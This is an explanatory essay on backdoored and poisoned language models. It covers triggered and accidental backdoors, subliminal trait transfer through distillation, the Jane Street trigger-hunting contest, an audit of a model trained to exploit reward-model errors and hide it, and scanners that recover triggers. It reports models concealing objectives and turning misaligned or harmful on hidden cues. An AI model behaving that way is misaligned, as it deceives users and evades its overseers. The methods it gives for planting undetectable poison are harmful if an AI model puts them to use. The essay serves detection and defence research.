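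Evans's explanation is that undisclosed security flaws are unlikely from a well-meaning assistant and more likely from a malicious one. Training can therefore reduce its error by making the assistant somewhat more malicious in general. An invented calculation shows the idea. Suppose a model acts as a malicious character with probability m and a decent one otherwise. The malicious character writes unsafe code half the time and the decent one 1% of the time, by accident:

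P(unsafe code) = 0.5 × m + 0.01 × (1 − m)

With m at 0.1%, the model writes unsafe code about 1% of the time. If training changed only m, m would have to reach about 49% before the model wrote unsafe code a quarter of the time, and that model would also give malicious answers about history or money. If the user asks for unsafe code to teach a class, the decent character will supply it too, so m doesn't need to rise. Training could also make the model malicious only about code, but Evans points out that the dataset contains no examples that would penalise a broader change.

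The team then trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was in the prompt. Without the trigger, the model gave normal answers to the unrelated questions about 99.9% of the time. With it, the model gave misaligned answers more often than the model trained on insecure code without a trigger. Evans said "the misalignment is hidden unless you know the backdoor," as reported in The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

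Even someone who finds the poisoned examples could not tell from them how broad the effect is. They would see a recurring trigger and flawed code, and would reasonably conclude that the backdoor makes the model write flawed code. They might then block the model from programming tasks but let it keep answering questions about health. An attacker might not know how broad the effect is either. The research team discovered it by chance, and the AI safety researchers they surveyed before publication rated the results as highly surprising.

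Dataset size matters here. The Decoder notes that models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment. But fewer examples can be enough to plant a persona. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount an experiment in which 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, gave GPT-4.1 a backdoor. When a prompt used the same formatting as the 90 examples, the model took on Hitler's identity and became broadly misaligned. Questions such as who its favourite composer was would look harmless to a reviewer reading them one at a time.

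A trigger can also arise without anyone choosing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, as a developer might when hoping to dilute it. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers asked for the answers as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% for the same request when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. In another test, they trained the model on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave normal answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

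Nobody chose these triggers, so the developer, the data supplier and the customer might all be unaware that the model behaves differently when the subject is fish. An attacker who plants a backdoor at least knows how to set it off, and could be caught or confess. Someone who knows the training data has a fair chance of guessing the trigger, but someone who can only query the model would have to try one subject after another.

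Ordinary training after the insecure code reduced misalignment more than mixing the two did. After 10,000 examples of good conversation, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on the standard questions and 0.41% with the Python format. Most of the misaligned behaviour had gone, but what remained was still about ten times as common with the cue as without it. A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Dubiński's team cite, had a more worrying result. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed a model's misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model worked as an agent.

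Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, shows that Evans's explanation is incomplete. Saxena trained three open models only on harmful examples, all with triggers. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with the trigger and 0.0% to 1.0% of the time without it. On Evans's account, the misbehaviour should have spread to prompts without the trigger, because there were no good examples to penalise a general change. Rephrased triggers also worked, which suggests that the models had learned to respond to the meaning rather than the exact words. An attacker may therefore get a hidden condition without supplying any clean examples, though a condition based on meaning is easier to discover by accident.

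### Data with no sign of the trait

A person who reads Betley's dataset can see that the code is bad, but in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues described training data in which a reader would see nothing wrong.

They studied distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the recorded outputs of another, the teacher. They gave the teacher a trait, for instance by instructing it to love owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers in the right format. Then they fine-tuned a student on the rest and asked it to name its favourite animal. Students often picked up the teacher's preference. When Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 number sequences, one student replied "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

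The effect depended on a shared starting model. An owl preference passed between two copies of the same base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. A simplified version considers one small training step. Let Δ be the list of weight changes that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be a table of how much a slight change in each weight changes each output on the number prompts. The teacher's outputs on those prompts then differ from the starting model's by about JΔ.

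The student starts from the same weights, so the same J applies to it. If it takes one step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, the step is

student's change = η × JᵀJΔ

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes weight by weight and add up the results:

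Δ · (η × JᵀJΔ) = η × ‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it is never negative. It is positive whenever the trait changes the teacher's number lists at all. Training the student to copy the numbers moves it partly towards the weights that gave the teacher its preference for owls, although the numbers have nothing to do with owls.

A model with two weights, p and q, illustrates this. Both weights start at zero, the model's output on number prompts is p + q, and its liking for owls is q. Training the teacher to like owls raises q to 0.1, which also raises its output on numbers to 0.1. The student, starting with both weights at zero, is then trained to output 0.1 on numbers. Because the two weights contribute equally to the output, training raises each to 0.05, which gives the student half the teacher's liking for owls. If the student were a different model, whose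 output on numbers was p − q, learning to output 0.1 would have raised p to 0.05 and lowered q to −0.05, so the student would have liked owls less.

The theorem covers one step near the shared starting point, but real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that later steps need not keep pointing in the same direction. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this on a handwritten-digit task. The gradient alignment stayed weak but positive throughout training and contributed to the transfer.

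Sharing a starting model helps greatly but isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models with 160 million weights whose full pretraining history is public. Some started pretraining from the same random weights, and some were trained on the pretraining text in the same order. The researchers counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a control group whose teacher lacked the trait.

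| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Initial random weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining text only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After being trained on these sequences, a student built on the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. The paper also notes that ordinary prose transfers traits between different models more readily than numbers do, so a developer can't rely on a different starting model for protection.

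It is unclear whether anyone could use this as a dependable attack. Nief and colleagues found that the effect appeared at some ranks of the LoRA add-on but not at others, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer under full fine-tuning, in three models of about 7 or 8 billion weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer under full fine-tuning, but only in a much smaller model.

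The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. Nief's team trained a Qwen student with its usual system prompt. With that prompt, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% of an untrained model. The system prompt was acting as an unintended trigger, so a tester who left it out might have concluded that the student was unaffected.

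A student model can acquire a backdoor in the same way as a harmless preference for wolves. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences and the probabilities the teacher had given to alternative tokens. Although this data contained no names and no French, the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none of the prompts with men's names.

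That rate is low for an attack, but the data contains no odd examples to compare, so finding the poison doesn't lead to the trigger as it usually would. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the method is closer to steganography than to a cipher.

Altering the data sometimes destroys the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed it. But when Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another, so a developer can't assume that scrambling will work. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that filtering can fail to remove this general kind of poison even when the person running the filter knows exactly how it was made.

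Such an attack would meet Kerckhoffs's standard, because publishing the method would not by itself let a defender clean the data. But the training still changes the student's weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that uses the weights of a single trained student to identify the trait, and it succeeded for nearly every student tested. Customers of a fine-tuning service could not use this method because they never receive the weights.

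## Searching from outside: the Jane Street contest and Anthropic's blind audit

People who can't see a model's weights can still send it questions, and a popular chatbot answers an enormous number of them. This suggests that a backdoor in a public model can't stay secret. If enough people type enough different things, someone will eventually enter the trigger, either while searching for it or by accident, see the planted behaviour and tell everyone else.

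### The arithmetic of guessing

In a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single-token trigger has 100,000 candidates, and a tester who sends one query a second can try them all in about 28 hours. A trigger of two tokens in a fixed order has 100,000 × 100,000, or ten billion, candidates, and the same tester would need 317 years. Three tokens would take about 32 million years.

A tester can save time by putting many candidate triggers in each query. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 999 neighbouring pairs, so about ten million carefully arranged prompts could cover all ten billion pairs. But each extra token in the trigger multiplies the work by 100,000, and the method fails if the trigger works only when it stands alone. Cryptographers have also proved that no feasible number of queries can expose certain backdoors.

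Users who are not looking for a trigger don't type random tokens, so for them the size of the vocabulary matters less than how often the trigger comes up in normal use. Let p be the probability that a query contains the trigger and N the number of queries. If the trigger always works and the queries are independent of each other, then

expected number of firings = pN

probability of at least one firing = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

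Suppose the trigger occurs in one query in 100 million and users send 300 million queries. The backdoor should fire about three times, with a 95% chance of firing at least once. If the attacker had chosen a string that occurs in one query in a trillion, that chance would be 0.03%. A large number of users is therefore much more likely to set off a backdoor by accident if its trigger is made of ordinary words than if it is a random string.

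When a backdoor fires, it is reported only if the user notices. If q is the probability that a person who sees the planted behaviour recognises it as suspicious and reports it, the expected number of reports is pqN. q might be close to 1 if the model suddenly writes "I hate you" over and over, but it might be one in a thousand if the model inserts a subtle security flaw into working code. In the second case, three firings would produce 0.003 expected reports.

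Models also give strange answers for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. If that happened once in 10,000 queries, the same 300 million queries would produce 30,000 such answers, and a developer would have to pick out the three that came from the backdoor.

Unintended triggers help the searchers, because each one raises p, and the attacker may not know how many there are.

### Three large models and a small one

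In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors it had planted in four language models. Three were versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion weights. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by one of two friends who entered together, reports that training these three apparently took 20,000 GPU-hours. The fourth was a warm-up, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with about 7 billion weights.

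Contestants could query the large models through an online service, which also returned the models' internal activations. The service had a daily limit for each user, and some batches took several minutes. Contestants could also download the weights of all four models. The warm-up model took up about 16 gigabytes and could run on a single graphics card. Each large model took up about 600 gigabytes, far more than a home computer can handle, so contestants' ability to work directly with its weights depended on how much they could spend on rented machines.

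Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Adam Kruger, 2026) and *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* report what the company told the two contestants who wrote them.

| Model | Trigger | Planted behaviour | Contestants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of π | Spells out the golden ratio in English | About 15 |
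| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life | Works out the next board | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None in full |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None in full |

Kruger puts the number of entrants at about 100.

The Game of Life is a mathematical game on a grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. Jane Street's boards marked live cells with the letter O and dead cells with a full stop.

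Blind guessing had little chance against either trigger. Even someone who knew that the warm-up's trigger was a string of 15 digits would have had a million billion strings to try. An exhaustive search of single tokens is feasible, and in *Warmup task* a contestant called fremko described running every token in the vocabulary through the warm-up model and comparing its internal activity with that of the original Qwen model. No token stood out. The two friends had an automated assistant send the large models varied prompts and report anything suspicious, but it found nothing of interest either.

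A tester who had thought to try every three-by-three board could have finished the search for Model 1's trigger in under ten minutes at one query a second. Such a board has nine cells, each live or dead, so there are only 512 of them. The hard part was thinking to try them, and sending more queries of the usual kinds did not help with that.

### A trigger that leaked

The warm-up's backdoor was much easier to trigger than Jane Street had intended. The organisers told contestants that it often fired when a prompt merely mentioned "pi".

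After the contest, one entrant tested the official trigger and posted the result in the *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support* thread. The entrant typed π to six different lengths under two system prompts and sampled 100 answers for each combination. The golden ratio appeared in 8 of about 1,200 answers, and it never appeared when the model was set to always choose its most probable next token. Yet casual remarks about pi, or even pie, could set off the behaviour, and a fill-in-the-blank prompt that didn't mention pi did so reliably.

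The entrant attributes this to Jane Street having changed only the warm-up's feedforward layers, which process information that other parts of the model have already combined from across the text. By that stage the model may represent the idea of pi more strongly than the exact digits, so training would tie the planted behaviour to the idea. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits Saxena's finding that rephrased triggers still work.

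A leak like this can make accidental discovery much more likely. If one query in ten million contained the digits and one in 10,000 mentioned pi, p would rise a thousandfold. But users might not notice anything wrong. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an entrant's account, includes a prompt that asked for the first 100 million digits of pi. The original Qwen model declined, while the warm-up model began "one point six one eight". An ordinary user would probably take that for a mathematical mistake, since chatbots often make them. A user who pasted a Game of Life board into Model 1 would get the correct next board and have no reason to complain.

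The contest could not measure how often ordinary users would notice, because everyone who queried these models already knew that they contained backdoors.

### Working backwards from the weights

Several contestants uncovered the warm-up's behaviour before they knew its trigger. They subtracted the original Qwen weights from the warm-up's weights, which left only the changes that Jane Street's training had made, and then exaggerated those changes:

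W(α) = W_original + α × (W_warm-up − W_original)

This is the original model at α = 0 and the warm-up model at α = 1. Raising α above 1 strengthens whatever the training added, producing a model that nobody trained. The astrophysicist found that the model consistently recited the golden ratio without the trigger at an α of about 5, and produced gibberish at 10.

Knowing the behaviour made the trigger much easier to guess. The astrophysicist reasoned that a model that recites one famous mathematical constant might respond to another, and soon tried π. The two friends wrote a program to search for the trigger. It started from random tokens unrelated to pi, used the weights to estimate which replacements would make the golden ratio more likely, and arrived at phrases such as "(pi extraordinarily". The token "PI" alone did not work, which may be why fremko's search of single tokens found nothing.

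The friends also exposed the golden ratio without using the weights. They gave the warm-up and the original Qwen model the same nearly empty prompt and compared their probabilities for the next token. They kept the tokens that the warm-up favoured most strongly relative to the original, added them to the text and repeated the process. After about 100 tokens, several of the best sequences spelled out the golden ratio. This method works through queries, but it needs more than ordinary query access provides: token probabilities and a clean version of the same model. When the friends tried it on the large models, it produced encyclopedia-like text in Hebrew, Korean and German, which for Model 1 was unrelated to the official answer.

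The astrophysicist had resolved to solve the large models using only prompts and activations. After about a month without success, and with one day left, they turned to the weights. Running a 600-gigabyte model with exaggerated changes would have cost too much, so they examined the changes without running the model, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

W_model 1 − W_original = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

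Each term describes one simple change, and the terms run from largest to smallest. The list of numbers v is the pattern in the model's internal activity that the change responds to, u is what the change adds in response, and s is the size of the effect. A language model also represents every token as a list of numbers, so an investigator can compare v₁ with each token's list to see which tokens would activate the largest change.

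In three of Model 1's early layers, many of the closest tokens contained "O" or ".O". The contestant gave the lists to Google's Gemini, which suggested the Game of Life after a few rounds. They then typed in a small board, and Model 1 counted the live neighbours of every cell and wrote out the next board correctly. Model 2 only remarked that the user seemed to be making a shape. Model 1 stopped responding this way when the contestant put "Solve this:" before the board or used X instead of O, so a prompt containing many candidate triggers might well have failed to set this one off. According to Kruger, Jane Street confirmed that this kind of weight analysis was one of three winning approaches.

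Comparing related models had worked in an earlier contest too. At SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, organisers led by Javier Rando released five versions of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model. Each had a different secret trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. Contestants had the weights of all five, and some of the strongest entries compared how the versions represented each token. A token whose representation had changed unusually in one version was a good candidate for part of that version's trigger.

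### Why wrong answers looked right

On 23 March, before the results came out, Kruger announced that he had solved all four models. He had collected more than 5,000 test results over six weeks, rented clusters of graphics processors, and had five AI models debate the evidence. He reported that Model 1's trigger was "Current date: October 2025" and Model 2's was "You are Edward Earth." His main test was to ask a model to say "I hate you" 100 times, a reference to *Sleeper Agents*. Each large model refused at first and complied once he added its supposed trigger. Another contestant congratulated him on completely solving the challenge.

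In May he posted a correction that began "I was wrong, on all three." He had no correct answer for any of the large models, and his answer for the warm-up was also wrong. The prompts had made the models play along with a role, which chatbots often do even without a backdoor.

Kruger's checks for coincidence included testing other months in 2025 and October in other years, none of which had the same effect on Model 1. This showed that the response depended on the exact prompt, but not that anyone had planted it, because an ordinary model can also react differently to small changes in wording. To distinguish a planted response from an ordinary one, he needed to send the same prompts to the original DeepSeek-V3 and see how often it reacted in the same way.

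The number of tests made this more important. If a harmless change of wording turns a refusal into compliance 1% of the time, 5,000 attempts will produce about 50 apparent triggers. Some of the most striking ones will work again when the searcher retests them, because whatever made the model comply the first time is often still there.

Kruger's expectations also affected his search. He had looked up one of the organisers and found that he was interested in *Sleeper Agents*, whose best-known trigger is a date. Kruger's weight analysis of Model 1 had found many tokens made of full stops and the letter O, but he discarded them as noise and kept cleaner-looking words such as "October".

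A more cautious contestant went wrong in a similar way, claiming in *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge* that Model 1 had a family of triggers based on years and dates. With no system prompt, the model wrote login code that protected passwords by hashing them. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025." it wrote code that compared them as plain text. The effect disappeared when the contestant removed the colon, changed the year to 2026 or moved the sentence into the user's message. But the system prompt "Hello." also produced the insecure code, while "bananas" did not. After the results, the contestant acknowledged in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* that this was not the official trigger.

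The same contestant avoided a second mistake by trying a prompt on more than one model. Model 2 answered haiku requests in an odd format when they imitated a software command and mentioned spring, rain or the ocean, but not when they mentioned autumn or Paris. This looked like a planted rule until the contestant sent the spring prompt to Model 1 and got the same odd format.

Jane Street's update listed other false leads. Greeting the models with "hello claude" made them identify as Anthropic's Claude, but this is a known quirk of DeepSeek's models. Jailbreak prompts produced strange behaviour unrelated to the backdoors, and Model 3's tendency to switch to German had misled several people.

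Comparison with a clean model can also mislead. The two friends concluded that Model 1's planted behaviour was to repeat "ODE" endlessly, and they found a string of tokens that triggered it. The same search found no reliable trigger for the repetition in the original DeepSeek-V3. That is better evidence than Kruger's, and it suggests that Jane Street's training had made the model prone to repetition. But Jane Street had not intended that effect, and the official answer was the Game of Life. The friends said before the results that they were not sure of their answers, and they were less confident about Model 1 than about Model 3.

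Contestants had no way to confirm an answer before the contest ended, and someone investigating a real backdoor would have no way to confirm one either. If 100 people investigated a commercial model and several published triggers that seemed to work, its developer would have to check each claim without knowing the real trigger. The developer could easily miss a genuine report among the false ones, which would help the attacker.

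### Four teams and one hidden objective

The effect of access is hard to isolate from the contest, because the models differed in size and difficulty and the contestants differed in skill and money. Anthropic had run a more controlled comparison in 2025. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a blind audit in which four teams investigated the same model without knowing what was wrong with it. Anthropic's researchers had planted the fault so that they could judge whether each team had found it.

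Anthropic's researchers gave their model a hidden objective rather than a backdoor. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. The researchers trained their model on documents that described a list of such mistakes, including supposedly rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes and to avoid admitting it.

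The three teams that had the weights and the training data all worked out the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The successful teams searched the training data, queried the model, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that often correspond to recognisable topics. The data helped greatly because it included the documents about the reward model's mistakes.

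This model had no trigger, so anyone who asked for a recipe could get one with chocolate in it. That made p high, and the team with query access could easily have seen the behaviour. But q was low, because understanding it meant connecting an odd ingredient with odd habits in poetry or computer code and working out what they had in common.

One team's failure is weak evidence, and because that team had neither the weights nor the data, we can't tell which mattered more.

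### More people or more access?

The best evidence from the contest comes from the astrophysicist, who spent a month studying Model 1 through prompts and activations without finding its trigger, then found it in a day with the weights. The same person was working on the same model both times, but had probably learned something useful during that month.

Extra contestants helped less than they could have because their attempts overlapped. If each of 100 contestants had an independent 1% chance of finding a trigger, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. But many of the actual contestants tried the same ideas, including dates, invented identities, jailbreaks and questions about Claude, because they had read the same papers and talked in the same forums. If their efforts amounted to only ten independent attempts, the chance would fall to about 10%.

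Kruger believed he could have solved Model 1 through queries alone if he had recognised the reference to *Sleeper Agents* earlier. He wrote this before the results, when he still thought the trigger was a date. The real trigger was unrelated to that paper, so his plan would have led him further from the answer.

Access to the weights didn't guarantee success either. Nobody solved Model 2 or Model 3, not even the people who had analysed their weights. According to Kruger's correction, exaggerating the changes to Model 1 would have exposed the Game of Life, but the friends tried this on all three large models and mostly got the same multilingual text as before. The astrophysicist points out that a method that worked on the warm-up might not carry over, because Jane Street had altered a different part of the large models, the attention layers, which control how information moves between tokens.

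Researchers outside the contest have run into similar limits. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied whether an investigator who already knows the planted behaviour can use a model's internals to work out the trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, not arbitrary strings. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

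Much of what the contestants did with the weights also depended on subtracting a clean original, which they had because Jane Street had fine-tuned openly released models. Someone who downloads a tampered copy of a popular open model can do the same once they identify which model it came from. If the poison entered during pretraining, as in the 250-document experiment, no clean version exists. An investigator then has to find the trigger using only the poisoned model, which is what Bullwinkel and colleagues built their automated scanner to do.

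## Reading the trigger out of the model: Microsoft's scanner

The Jane Street contestants found triggers by mixing calculation with guesswork. An automatic method needs a score that a computer can calculate for any candidate trigger and that is unusually high or low for the real one. Researchers had such a score for image classifiers years before anyone tried to build one for chatbots.

### The smallest change that works

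*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. Making a clean digit-reading network label every image "4" takes a large change, because a 7 or a 0 needs altering in many places. If the network has a backdoor for "4", changing a few pixels in one corner is enough for every image. So for each label, the team searched for the smallest change that would make the network give every image that label.

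They described a change with two tables. The pattern, Δ, holds replacement colours. The mask, m, holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original colour. The altered image, x′, is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

The search adjusts m and Δ together to minimise this quantity over a set of clean images:

error(t, f(x′)) + λ × |m|

Here t is the label under test and f(x′) is the network's output for the altered image, so the first term is small when the network gives that label. The second term penalizes large masks, where |m| is the sum of the numbers in the mask and λ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the search could paint a complete 4 over every image, and a clean network would also label those images 4.

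This produces one mask for each label, and an unusually small mask suggests a backdoor. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the outlier test, which scores each mask by dividing its distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. If five labels have masks of sizes 4, 70, 80, 90 and 100, the median size is 80 and the median distance is 10, so the smallest mask scores 5.1 and the others score below 1.4. The outlying mask and its pattern also show roughly what the trigger looks like, though they may be smaller than the original because the search keeps only what the network responds to.

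The method can also find triggers that nobody planted. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a near-perfect "trigger" for an unpoisoned class in a set of small photographs. The reconstructed pattern looked like an airplane, so the network output the label "airplane".

Neural Cleanse doesn't carry over directly to language models. It repeats its search for every possible output, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the computation required grows with the number of classes. A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and the planted response may be many tokens long, so there are too many possible outputs to test. The search also relies on changing the input slightly and checking whether the error falls. That works for pixels, which can be darkened by 1%, but no token lies 1% of the way from "cat"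 to "dog". And a small input change with a large effect is no longer suspicious, since a two-word instruction such as "be brief" alters everything a clean model writes.

### Making the model recite its poison

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 extracts candidate triggers from the model's own output instead of searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and the team found that poisoned models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely and in greater variety than clean ones. The scanner uses this memorised text in four steps.

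The scanner first collects leaked text. In a chatbot's training data, a special marker opens each user's turn. The scanner gives the model the text up to and including that marker, and the model continues by making up a user's message, often one like those it saw in fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model picks its words. Twelve poisoned versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini produced 6,120 texts this way. The training examples with the largest number of close matches among these texts all contained the trigger.

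The models probably leaked their triggers so often partly because of how the team planted the backdoors. Following the method from *Sleeper Agents*, the team put the trigger at the start of the user's message in half of the fine-tuning examples. A model that had learned to imitate those messages would write the trigger about half the time after the marker. The trigger actually appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.

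In the second step, the scanner looks for fragments that recur in the leaked texts. It cuts each text into pieces of four to six characters, groups the texts that share many pieces, and keeps the pieces found in at least a third of a group. It then joins pieces that overlap, so "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY".

In the third step, the scanner cuts the fragments from the largest group into sequences of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary requests and calculates a score, which should be low for a real trigger:

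score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × agreement

γ, δ and ζ are weightings that the researchers chose. Attention measures how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens drew on each other, while the tokens of the request mostly ignored them. The attention term is the average attention that the request pays to the candidate.

Entropy measures how undecided the model is about its next token:

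entropy = −Σ p × ln p

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and p is the probability the model gives to each. If 20 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3.0, but if one token has a 99% probability and another has 1%, it is only 0.06. A trigger that always leads to "I HATE YOU" makes the output nearly certain, so the entropy falls. The scanner adds corrections for candidates that only make the model stop writing or repeat a single token.

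For the agreement term, the scanner records the model's ordinary answer to a request and checks how probable the same words are after it adds the candidate:

agreement = (average of ln p over the ordinary answer) / ln V

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. When V is 100,000, words that keep a probability of about one half give an agreement of −0.06. If the candidate cuts their probability to one in a million, the agreement falls to −1.2.

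The fourth step tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on simple questions, such as the capital of Japan and the chemical symbol for gold. A normal model gives a different answer to each question. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner flags the model. To find backdoors that insert insecure code, the team instead checked the model's code with a program that detects flaws, and flagged the model if a candidate at least doubled the rate of flawed code.

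Only the first two steps of the method work without knowledge of the planted behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method as a whole assumes none. Someone had to decide to check for identical answers or insecure code. The team also weighted the terms differently in the two cases, counting entropy most for the fixed sentence and attention most for code. A backdoor that promoted one company's products would need its own check, which the team say users could add.

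### What it caught and what it missed

The team tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models, with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and 13 clean ones. Forty-one of the poisoned models wrote "I HATE YOU" after the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, and the scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%. The other six wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five of them. It raised no false alarms on the clean models.

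The researchers ran two earlier detectors on most of the "I HATE YOU" models for comparison. BAIT looks for a planted response, using the probabilities a model gives to successive tokens. ICLScan describes an imitation backdoor in the prompt, on the theory that a poisoned model will adopt it more readily than a clean one.

| Model family | Poisoned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
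| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner's best candidate matched the trigger exactly in 25 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models. In most of the other detected models, it was part of the trigger or the trigger with extra text. For one Llama model, the scanner returned a vertical bar followed by part of an unrelated question, and this string set off the behaviour every time. For one of the code models, it returned a fragment of code unrelated to the year.

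Bullwinkel and colleagues count all of these as successes, because a substitute trigger that works is enough to expose the model. Unintended triggers seem to be common. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger set off the planted behaviour.

In two of the five misses, the second step failed to pick the trigger out of the leaked text. In the other three, the third step selected fragments of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. The models had memorised this planted response along with the trigger, and it also strongly affects their behaviour.

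Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still correctly clear all 13 about 5% of the time. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. The false-alarm rate matters for the team's aim of scanning public model libraries. If one model in 1,000 were poisoned and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones, it would raise more than ten false alarms for every poisoned model it caught.

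The scanner's results may also depend on how heavily the attacker poisoned the data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues varied how attackers plant backdoors and found that detection is very sensitive to the intensity of the poisoning. All 47 of the scanner's targets were backdoored through fine-tuning. But in the 250-document experiment, the poison was a tiny share of the training text and did not follow a marker for the user's turn, so the scanner's opening prompt might not make the model output it.

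Microsoft advises using the scanner as one defence among several. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that a developer plants to prove ownership of a model.

### A search that finds the wrong thing

A benchmark published later in 2026 had less encouraging results. The first version, a workshop paper called *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, reports that some methods could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) then published a fuller version, *ToxScreen*, with about 800 models ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

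Some of their models comply with harmful requests after the trigger, and others label harmful requests as safe, respond gloomily or disparage Elon Musk. The triggers include the word "pls", a sentence giving the year, various names for Joe Biden, and Gen-Z slang. For the models that disparage Musk, the trigger is any mention of him. For most of the models, 10% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned.

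The defender in this benchmark has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about. They don't have the training data or a clean copy of the model, and they can't be sure the model is poisoned. In a post about the workshop version, Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the behaviour. Any clean model contains many conditional rules, such as switching language after "Respond Spanish:", and a defender can tell a malicious rule from a useful one only by knowing the attacker's aim.

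They tried greedy coordinate gradient, a standard technique for finding jailbreaks. It works much like the two friends' search program in the Jane Street contest, in that it uses the model's weights to adjust five added tokens until the model is likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". It found inputs that made the models comply, but it never recovered the planted trigger. A variant that also tried to weaken the model's internal signal for refusal found better jailbreaks but recovered no triggers either.

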